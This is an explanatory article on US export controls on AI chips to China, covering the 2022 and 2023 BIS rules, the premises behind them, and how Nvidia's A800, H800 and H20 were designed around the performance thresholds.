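# US export controls on AI chips, from the October 2022 rule to the aftermath of DeepSeek-R1

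## How US export controls work, and why chips were thought to protect a lead

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require a company to get a licence from the Commerce Department before it sends certain advanced processors to China and some other countries. The present rules date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces them, has rewritten them several times since. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, says the controls are meant to keep the American lead in advanced chips and the AI that runs on them, and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. These aims rest on the view that a rival with less compute falls behind in AI. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and it depends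 on the number and quality of chips.

### What the chips do

A large language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of text, called a token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and most of its work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor runs varied instructions very quickly, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first sold for video games, suits this work because it does thousands of simple multiplications at once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI chips, although Google and Amazon now design their own processors.

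During training, a program repeatedly predicts a token in the data, measures its error and slightly adjusts the model's weights. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per weight per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which required about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A single chip running nonstop at 300 trillion operations a second would need about 33 years to do that, and a thousand of them would need about twelve days if they could work together perfectly.

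Large AI models do not fit on a single chip. GPT-3's weights alone fill 350 gigabytes, while Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2020, had room for at most 120 gigabytes of memory. Engineers split the model across several chips. They also run many copies at once on different portions of the data, and the copies have to combine their updates to the weights before the next step can begin. If the links between chips are slow, processors sit idle. This is why the rules cover interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, as well as raw speed. Clusters have also grown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of more than 500 machines, describes systems of over 10,000 chips as rare in 2019; by 2024 the AI company xAI was running one with 200,000.

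Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, has two stages. The model first takes in the whole prompt at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed is the main limit, as in training. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which strains memory instead because the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) reports only about two operations per byte of weights read in this second stage.

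The speed a chip can reach is the smaller of its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte. A chip that can do 300 trillion operations a second and read 2 trillion bytes a second needs 150 operations per byte to reach its peak rate. At two operations per byte, it does 4 trillion a second, a little over 1% of its peak. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But it also keeps a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation and has to reread it at every step. Patel and Singh explain that this part of the work stays limited by memory however many users share the machine.

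Memory matters as much as the processor. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside the processor, which limits how fast the processor can receive data. Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that one measure of arithmetic speed on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, make this bandwidth shortage worse. A chip can be mediocre at training but very good at inference, so regulators will miss it if they limit only arithmetic speed.

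### Who makes them

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market but own no factories, so TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory. The factories depend on tools from a handful of firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit office, notes that a single production step may depend on a limited number of suppliers. American firms supply enough of those steps to give the US government some control over chips that never enter the United States.

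### The legal machinery

The US controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute had last expired in 2001, and presidents had used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The 2018 Act has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021).

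BIS uses the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a number, a technical description and a reason for control. The most relevant entry here is 3A090, created in October 2022, which defines the advanced chips that need a licence. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods rather than software or know-how. To decide whether a chip needs a licence, an exporter compares it with the description, then considers its destination, recipient and intended use. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the president. BIS has 90 days to decide on the application or escalate it.

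Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license application unless the applicant shows exceptional grounds, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its merits. The policy also affects how many companies apply. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review and forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

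The Entity List names foreign companies and people, rather than specifying products. A committee of officials lists those whose activities it judges contrary to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them even goods that would not otherwise need one. Its weakness is that it covers only the firms and subsidiaries named. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which had been on the list since 2019, sold its Honor business to a government consortium in November 2020. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing American technology.

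BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips that never pass through the United States, such as one that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai, based on the tools used to make them. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made item falls under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which some "major component" is itself such a product. BIS (2022) interprets that phrase about as broadly as possible, counting any equipment used in any stage of production, including testing. One qualifying machine on the line is enough, and in practice every advanced chip plant has at least one. An AI chip must also fit 3A090 or a related entry, and the seller must know that it is bound for a restricted country or a company headquartered in one. Under the regulations, knowing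 this includes being aware of a high probability that it is true.

BIS can also act without changing the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for particular goods going to particular customers or countries. The letter binds only its recipient, but BIS (2024) treats a breach like a breach of any other licence requirement, with administrative or criminal penalties. The White House official Tarun Chhabra said in a public conversation a week before the first chip rule that such letters tend to come before a public regulation (transcript in Brookings, *Global China*, 2022).

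Export control rules can take effect abruptly. Most federal agencies have to publish a draft and take comments before a rule becomes binding, but the U.S. Code exempts export controls from that procedure. BIS issued its main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as interim final rules, which it could enforce before the public comment period ended. It told GAO that one reason was to prevent stockpiling, though this doesn't fully work because drafting a rule takes months and news of it spreads. BIS then used the comments to write the next version, which partly explains why the controls have gone through so many versions.

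### Five premises

Officials rarely list their reasons for these controls. The five premises below are an interpretation of the rules, and describe what needs to be true, or nearly true, for a given control to do what its drafters wanted.

The scale premise is the belief that AI capability depends on large quantities of advanced chips, so that having fewer holds a country back. Respectable research supported it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that each tenfold increase in compute cut prediction error by about 11%, a pattern that held across many orders of magnitude. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the compute they used and training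 them on too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size that had used the same compute.

Both papers predate the October 2022 rule, and the industry was already behaving as if they were right. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. It attributes the rise in the performance of leading machines about equally to more chips and to better ones. But the two earlier papers measured error in predicting text, and policymakers drew the link to national power themselves. Chinchilla had also already suggested that a better method could substitute for hardware. If Chinese laboratories kept matching the best American models with a small fraction of the compute, that would undermine the premise that chips protect a lead. A single match would be weaker evidence, because everyone can soon adopt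 a better method, and the side with more chips can use it on a larger scale. A chip shortage would still limit how many people or automated agents a finished model could serve.

Restricting a good achieves little if the buyer can make it at home or get it elsewhere. The substitution premise is the belief that China cannot soon make comparable chips in comparable numbers. Chhabra explained at Brookings that controls make no sense where "basically overnight you can replicate the technology", so the government looked for things that take years of accumulated engineering, chipmaking tools above all. He did not say that China could never replicate them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has directed the government since 1969 to consider whether a good is available from foreign sources, and the test in the regulations covers both quality and quantity. One impressive Chinese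 processor is therefore little evidence against the premise, which would be refuted if Chinese industry made such processors by the million, along with the memory they need.

The threshold premise is that technical specifications can separate the chips that matter from those that are safe to sell. Some such line is hard to avoid, because gaming computers use chips closely related to those that train models, and nobody in Washington proposed to ban gaming chips wholesale. The 2022 threshold combined computing power with interconnect speed, on the theory that a chip that exchanges data slowly with other chips is of little use in a large cluster. But engineers can design chips to fall just under a published limit. If those chips do nearly the same job, or if buyers can make up the difference with a larger number of weaker chips, the specification is measuring the wrong thing. It can also become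 outdated as the work shifts, for example from training towards inference.

Lictence requirements apply to shipments, so the rules depend on the location premise, the belief that controlling where chips are shipped controls who uses them. This is roughly true of a missile part, but a chip in a data centre can serve a customer on another continent, and its owner may be a subsidiary of a company based in a third country. BIS partly acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it extended the licence requirement to firms headquartered in China wherever they operate, a requirement that BIS (2026) restated in guidance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the 2023 rules still let Chinese companies rent time on advanced chips from cloud providers, including American ones. Such lawful remote use is a flaw in the premise itself, unlike smuggling, which is a failure of enforcement.

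Most of the political argument has been about the denial premise, the belief that withholding advanced chips protects the lead better than selling China older ones. This belief fitted the policy announced in September 2022 by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, of seeking as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Supporters argue that every chip sold adds to China's compute and fills a gap that its own industry cannot. Opponents argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products and help fund the next generation of American chips, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Opponents can also cite the 2018 Act, whose policy statement, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, ties national security to American leadership in technology, and that leadership to firms that can compete in global markets.

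The Congressional Research Service counters the argument from dependence by pointing out that Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance in chips, and that it tends to shut foreign firms out as its own become capable. China's 2014 plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030 came eight years before the first of these rules. Evidence would count against denial if it showed that the controls made Chinese chipmakers advance faster than they otherwise would have, by enough to outweigh the compute that China went without in the meantime. This is hard to measure, and the answer also depends on the substitution premise, because the longer China needs to build comparable chips, the more each refused sale sets it back.

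## The October 2022 rule: limits on chip speed and chip-to-chip connections

The US government imposed its first limits on AI chips for China by letter, six weeks before the October rule. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips, or any system containing them, to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to Nvidia's filing to the US stock market regulator, which WorldECR quoted in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. AMD stopped selling its MI250 chip in China but believed the restrictions did not affect its MI100, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

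The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified Nvidia's notice as an "is informed" letter, which binds only its recipient, and linked it to a section of the regulations on military users. The firm noted that BIS rarely used such letters. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, the August letter also required a licence for any future Nvidia chip if both its peak performance and its chip-to-chip connections equalled or exceeded the A100's.

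Nvidia risked losing about $400 million in sales for the quarter and having some of its own engineering work disrupted. The government soon authorised the exports Nvidia needed to continue developing the H100 and let it keep filling orders through its Hong Kong facility, Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

### The two-part test

On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) turned the letter's two measurements into a general rule. Its entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both fast connections to other chips and fast arithmetic. From 21 October a company needed a licence to send China such a chip, or a computer containing one, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It expected the chip controls to add 1,600 licence applications a year.

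For connections, the limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs. Traffic to volatile memory, which includes HBM, did not count. For arithmetic, the limit was a score of 4800. An exporter worked out the score by multiplying the chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles:

processing score = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

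A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Chips can often process twice as many numbers when each is half as long, so a plain count of operations would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise. Exporters had to use the format with the highest score and ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some of the zeros. Slowing a chip's connections with a removable software lock did not avoid the connection limit, which applied to any chip that could be programmed to reach it.

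In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told exporters that BIS wanted to reach only the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence. She did not explain in any detail why the rule required fast connections as well as high chip speed, but the way large models are trained suggests a reason. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging results, but a gaming computer or an office server has little use for fast links, which take up space on the chip and use power. A manufacturer that includes them probably expects customers to build large clusters. The connection limit therefore served as a rough test of a chip's purpose and kept the rule from covering fast chips that people buy one at a time.

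The drawback of this approach was that arithmetic speed alone could never trigger the control. A chip with links just under 600 GB/s could be ten times faster than the A100 and still not fall under 3A090. The test also did not include memory bandwidth, which limits how quickly a chip can generate answers.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia had a replacement for the A100 within weeks. Chinese computer sellers were already advertising the chip, the A800, by early November, according to *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022). Nvidia told Lee that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it. It would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. The production date suggests that Nvidia designed the chip around the August letter, since six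 weeks is very little time to change a processor.

Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4992, 4% over the limit. Its main link, NVLink, runs at 600 GB/s, and a standard connector, PCIe, adds 64 GB/s. These figures are so close to the limits that BIS very likely used the A100 as its reference point. The computer maker Lenovo sold servers with the A800. *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, from Lenovo Press, gives the speed of NVLink, which is 400 GB/s on the A800, as the only difference between the two chips.

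In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next-generation chip, the H100. It would not disclose how the export version, the H800, differed, but Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* cites a source in the Chinese chip industry who said that the main change was to cut the transfer rate by about half. The H100 figures in the table come from Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU*, with the advertised speeds halved because they are for sparse data. The table is based on the assumption that the H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed.

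| Chip | Processing score (limit 4800) | NVLink plus PCIe, GB/s (limit 600) | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4992 | 400 + 64 = 464 | No |
| H100 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | ≈ 15,800 | about 450 + 128 = 578 | No |

The H800 undermined the rule more than the A800 did. The A800 was a slightly weaker version of the A100, a chip from 2020. The H800 had more than three times the A100's score, yet it could be legally exported to China when the A100 could not. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800 by the time Reuters reported its existence, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek later trained models on it. In October 2023, the Biden administration moved to stop sales of both the A800 and the H800 (Fortune, 2023).

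### What the slower link cost

Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, called the A800 a repackaged A100 but told Lee that its slower link was a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

GPT-3 has 96 layers, each of which represents a token as 12,288 two-byte numbers. If eight chips in one server split the arithmetic of every layer, a common method has them combine their partial results four times per layer in training, twice when computing the prediction and twice when computing the corrections to the weights. Each chip sends about 16.5 megabytes per token. This takes 55 millionths of a second on the A100, whose link carries 300 GB/s in each direction, and 83 on the A800. On either chip, each chip's share of the arithmetic takes about 420 millionths of a second at peak speed.

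If the chips stop calculating while they exchange data, the A100 takes about 476 microseconds per token and the A800 about 503, or 6% longer. In practice, chips run well below their peak arithmetic speed. If they run at half their peak speed and the links still run at full speed, the A800 takes about 3% longer.

The same calculation gives a larger slowdown for the newer chips, because they do arithmetic faster and so spend a larger share of their time sending data to each other. The H100 needs about 169 millionths of a second per token, the H800 about 206, or 22% more, and the A100 about 476. On this estimate, a Chinese company could train GPT-3 more than twice as fast with legal H800s as with the same number of banned A100s. These percentages are only a guide, because other models and other ways of dividing the work can involve much more traffic, but the H800's lead over the A100 is large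 enough that it would remain even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

To meet the limit, Nvidia slowed the A800's NVLink, the fastest link in the system, which in the A100's generation mostly joined chips inside a server. Traffic between servers went through network cards, which typically connect by PCIe, a slower link that ran at 64 GB/s on both the A100 and the A800. Lam's point is therefore weaker for the A800 than it first appears. It is stronger for the H100's generation, which could extend NVLink across several servers.

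Engineers had several ways to recover the lost time. They could schedule the work so that chips exchange one set of results while calculating the next, so a slower link adds no delay unless the exchange takes longer than the calculation. They could give each chip a few whole layers of the model, so that it passes on results only after its last layer, although some chips then sit idle at the start and end of each batch. Or they could send 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the traffic and more than offsets the A800's one-third slower link, but developers then have to check that the rounding doesn't harm the model. All of these methods take skilled programming. A company without the programmers could buy more chips instead. At a 6% penalty, 106 A800s do roughly the work of 100 A100s.

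### Tools, people and supercomputers

In the other half of the rule, BIS tried to stop China from making its own chips, and this part took effect first. From 7 October companies needed a licence to send China certain chipmaking tools that, according to Kendler, only American firms produced. They also needed one to send any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory that they knew was making advanced chips. For processors, that meant chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon. BIS set separate thresholds for two kinds of memory chip. It also restricted parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking tools.

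A factory with tools from many countries can still depend on American engineers to keep them running. From 12 October, any "US person" needed a licence to help such a factory, even if the goods involved were otherwise outside US jurisdiction. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Officials would treat applications more leniently, reviewing them case by case, for factories in China whose owners were American or from an allied country.

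BIS wrote a separate control for supercomputers, which it defined as systems capable of 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is a hall about 17 metres square and 4 metres high. At the peak speeds on their specification sheets, about 5,100 A100s or 5,100 A800s would reach the speed threshold. In principle, a company could sell A800s freely but needed a licence if it knew they were going into a supercomputer that met this definition. Exporters could find this hard to determine. Kendler gave the example of a customer whose computing power was public but whose floor space was not, and suggested that the exporter ask BIS for guidance. BIS expected this control to produce five extra licence applications a year.

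The rule also extended the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to cover many more goods made abroad. These organisations included SenseTime and Megvii, which make facial recognition software, and the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in two supercomputers that the US government believed were helping nuclear weapons work. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, where ordinary export controls would not reach them.

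### The reasons given, and Sullivan's speech

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems, improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. Alan Estevez, who led the agency, said in its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that his job was to keep sensitive technology with military uses from China's military, intelligence and security services.

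Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had described a broader aim in a speech to a technology conference. According to the White House text, he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced processors and memory. Sullivan also said the sanctions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could go beyond prevention to harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

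The two accounts imply different tests of success. Selling chips to a Chinese online retailer does no harm if the worry is China's military and the chips stay with the retailer, but it works against the aim of the largest possible US lead because it strengthens China's AI industry. Officials connected the two accounts through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research, which they said made it hard to tell who would eventually use a chip. Kendler went further and quoted Sullivan's formula as the goal of the new measures.

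Yet she also told exporters that BIS had drawn the controls narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible, and the chip test reflects that second priority much more clearly than the first. The test set no limit on arithmetic speed for chips with connections slower than 600 GB/s, and an agency seeking the largest possible lead would have had little reason to allow that. The chipmaking controls fit Sullivan's speech far better than the chip test does.

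### Early objections

William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, a Washington think tank, objected to the new doctrine before the rule came out. In *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export revenue and which the country was counting on for future innovation. He preferred the older policy of controlling fewer items more strictly. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, suggested that the August restrictions might hold back other fields of technology as well as China's and Russia's militaries.

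Officials answered concerns about lost revenue by citing the rule's narrow scope. In his speech, Sullivan had also pointed to $52 billion of new federal money for the American chip industry, but much of that was for manufacturing, and Nvidia and AMD own no factories. Nvidia's freedom to sell other chips protected it at first. In the *NVDA 3Q23 transcript*, a record of its earnings call for the quarter that ended in October 2022, Nvidia reported that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the effect of the restrictions. This is decent evidence that the immediate financial damage was small. But it also indicates that Chinese customers were still getting chips they wanted, so it does little to show that a stricter control would have caused equally small losses.

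Another objection was that a ban would push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chipmakers and give those firms the money and experience to catch up. The government responded mostly through the chipmaking half of the rule, because demand would not help a Chinese factory that could not buy the tools. BIS also stopped Chinese designers from using factories abroad instead to make chips above the limits.

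That reply depended on cooperation from other countries, because Dutch and Japanese firms also make essential tools. BIS had issued the rule unilaterally. Reinsch doubted that the allies who had joined the sanctions on Russia would do the same against China, where there was no comparable crisis. Kendler accepted that joint controls work better, and said that in 2023 the government would propose its limits on tools to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. She also promised that officials reviewing licence applications would consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere.

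The rule probably did little to encourage Chinese chipmaking at this stage. A company that could buy an A800 had little commercial reason to switch to an untested Chinese chip, though it might have wanted a second supplier in case the US changed the rules again.

### The premises behind the rule

The whole rule was based on the premise that AI capability depends on large quantities of advanced chips. BIS was worried about chips that could work together in large numbers, and it wrote a separate control for supercomputers containing thousands of them. But it did not limit how many A800s a Chinese company could buy, except in the rare case where the seller knew they were going into a supercomputer.

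The rule assumed that China could not soon make comparable chips itself, and BIS took more care to support this assumption than the others. It restricted China's access to tools, parts, foreign factories and American engineers to prolong the country's weakness in chipmaking. These measures were harder to avoid than a limit on a single chip specification.

BIS relied on the location premise, that controlling where chips go controls who uses them, but gave it less thought. The licence requirement for finished chips applied only to shipments to China, including Hong Kong, so a Chinese company could still use them in a data centre in another country. The denial premise, that withholding chips protects the lead better than selling older ones, applied only to chips above the limits, and the United States still allowed sales of chips below them.

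The chip controls therefore depended on the premise that specifications can separate the chips that matter from those that are safe to sell. The A800 was a warning that this premise might fail, but BIS could have defended the chip as a modest but real downgrade. It could not defend the H800 this way, because the H800 was better than the banned A100 at the work the rule was supposed to prevent.

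## The October 2023 update: closing the gap that let the A800 and H800 through

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the A800 and H800 on 17 October 2023 by removing the limit Nvidia had designed them around. How fast a chip exchanged data with other chips no longer affected whether it needed a licence for China. The bureau's press release for the new rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and a review of how the 2022 rule had affected national security.

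In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned from press reports, public comments and the intelligence agencies that some chips the 2022 rule did not restrict offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. Tom's Hardware reported that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training models on the H800 without significant problems. That is plausible, since the H800 was much faster than the banned A100 even with its slower link. In reply to one commenter, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the old measure of transfer rate, but the new text of 3A090 contains no such limit.

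The connection limit had also kept gaming chips out of the rule, because they have little use for fast links. Without that limit, BIS needed another way to tell gaming chips from data-centre chips. It also wanted to stop buyers from getting round a per-chip limit by linking more chips together.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS kept the 2022 arithmetic score but renamed it total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more tightly, because commenters had complained that the industry has no agreed meaning for an "operation". The new formula counts multiply-accumulates, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third:

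TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip and, as before, uses the number format that gives the highest result. The A100 can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4992, the same as its score under the old formula.

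A TPP of 4800 was now enough to require a licence, whatever the chip's connections. But a manufacturer could still divide a powerful design into several small chips, each below 4800, and sell the customer more of them. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in square millimetres)

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area covers logic dies whose transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, generally those made at 16 nanometres or below. CSET reports that Assistant Secretary Kendler clarified in a November 2023 briefing that the whole logic die counts but separate memory stacks do not. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's density by putting more memory beside it.

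Dividing a chip into pieces lowers the TPP of each piece but leaves the density the same. The A100 has a density of 6.04, because its TPP of 4992 comes from a die of 826 square millimetres. If Nvidia split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1664, far below 4800, but a density of 6.04. BIS set its main density limit at 5.92, so all three would still need a licence. For data-centre chips going to China, the bands worked as follows:

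| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial (3A090.a) |
| 1600 to below 4800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial (3A090.a) |
| 1600 to below 4800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice (3A090.b) |
| 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | Advance notice (3A090.b) |
| 2400 to below 4800 | Below 1.6 | None under 3A090 |
| 1600 to below 2400 | Below 3.2 | None under 3A090 |
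| Below 1600 | Any | None under 3A090 |

In *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) calculated both measures for a range of chips. Google's TPUv4 has a TPP of 4400 but a density of 7.81, so the density limit alone puts it in the strictest band. Nvidia's older V100, with a TPP of 2000 and a density of 2.45, needs no licence. CSET suggests that officials used two measures to separate chips like these. They probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1600, but that limit alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips.

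The density limit made it more expensive, but not impossible, to build a large cluster from weaker chips. A quarter of an A100 would have a TPP of 1248 and need no licence. BIS made this option less attractive by measuring whole circuit boards, so a manufacturer could not put four quarters on one board and sell them as separate chips. A buyer would have to link many small boards, each with its own memory and connections. The other option was to use large chips with low density, which need much more silicon for the same amount of arithmetic.

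### Gaming chips and the 25-day notice

To spare gaming chips, BIS exempted any chip with a TPP below 4800 that was not "designed or marketed" for data centres. According to CSET, officials and lawyers would look at a chip's features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and at how its maker advertised it. Fast links still mattered a little, as evidence of a chip's purpose. BIS was not fully satisfied with this test and asked the public how to make it more precise.

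The update created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for gaming chips with a TPP of 4800 or more, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, and for the data-centre chips in 3A090.b. To send one to China, an exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS 25 days ahead. BIS and other agencies then decided whether the sale could go ahead without a licence. One notice covered several shipments under the same order. Exporters could not use the exception for military buyers or military uses.

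BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, which suggests it wanted to monitor this trade more than stop it. CSET noted that BIS had not published the standard it would use to judge the notifications. Goujon and Kleinhans wrote that these chips were in a grey zone, and that any company selling high-end chips to China had to weigh the risk that BIS would change the limits after seeing how the industry worked around them.

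### Three chips under the new test

The A800 and H800 had the same or nearly the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced, so the new rule restricted both. The H800 figures assume that it matched the H100, which has a performance density of 19.45.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4992 | 6.04 | Licence, presumption of denial |
| H800 | About 15,800 | About 19.4 | Licence, presumption of denial |
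| H20 | 2368 | 2.9 | No licence or notice under 3A090 |

Nvidia's replacement, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. That gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2368, just below the 2400 at which exporters would have had to give notice. Nvidia built the chip on the H100's die, which measures about 814 square millimetres by Goujon and Kleinhans' figures. Its performance density is therefore 2368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1600 and 2400.

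Nvidia lowered the density by disabling much of the H100's arithmetic while keeping the whole die. This worked because the formula includes disabled silicon in the die area. It was wasteful, since an H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 for 15% of the arithmetic, but it was quick. On 9 November, 23 days after BIS released the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. They expected mass production within a month, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) later put mass production of the H20 in the second quarter of 2024.

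By the two official measures, the H20 was only slightly better than the V100. BIS had set the thresholds high enough to leave out old chips that it did not consider worth controlling, and Nvidia designed a new chip that also fell below them.

### What the H20 kept

The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and can read it at 4.0 trillion bytes a second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists lower figures for the H100, 80 gigabytes and 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The H20's NVLink connections run at 900 gigabytes a second, as on the H100, while the A800's ran at 400, a comparison Guru3D also made. BIS no longer limited connection speed, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it.

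The H20 was much slower for training. A buyer would need nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and together they would draw about 2,700 watts instead of 700. The GPT-3 calculation used earlier for the A800 and H800 gives about 924 millionths of a second per token for a server of eight H20s, compared with 476 for A100s and 206 for H800s. By this measure BIS got what it wanted, because the best Nvidia chip that China could freely buy went from more than twice as fast as the A100 to about half as fast.

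Inference is different, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates its answer. At two operations for each byte read from memory, the H20 can do 8 trillion operations a second and the H100 6.7 trillion, so the H20 is 19% faster despite having 15% of the H100's arithmetic capacity. Patel and colleagues likewise found that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and their headline names the H20.

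That advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because arithmetic then matters more. With 8-bit numbers, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous conversations, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. These figures leave out the intermediate results that the chip stores for each conversation, which favour the H20 because they put more load on memory. The H20 can also store more of them, since a model whose weights fill 60 gigabytes leaves 36 gigabytes free on an H20 and 20 on an H100. But the H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at processing a long prompt, which depends on arithmetic.

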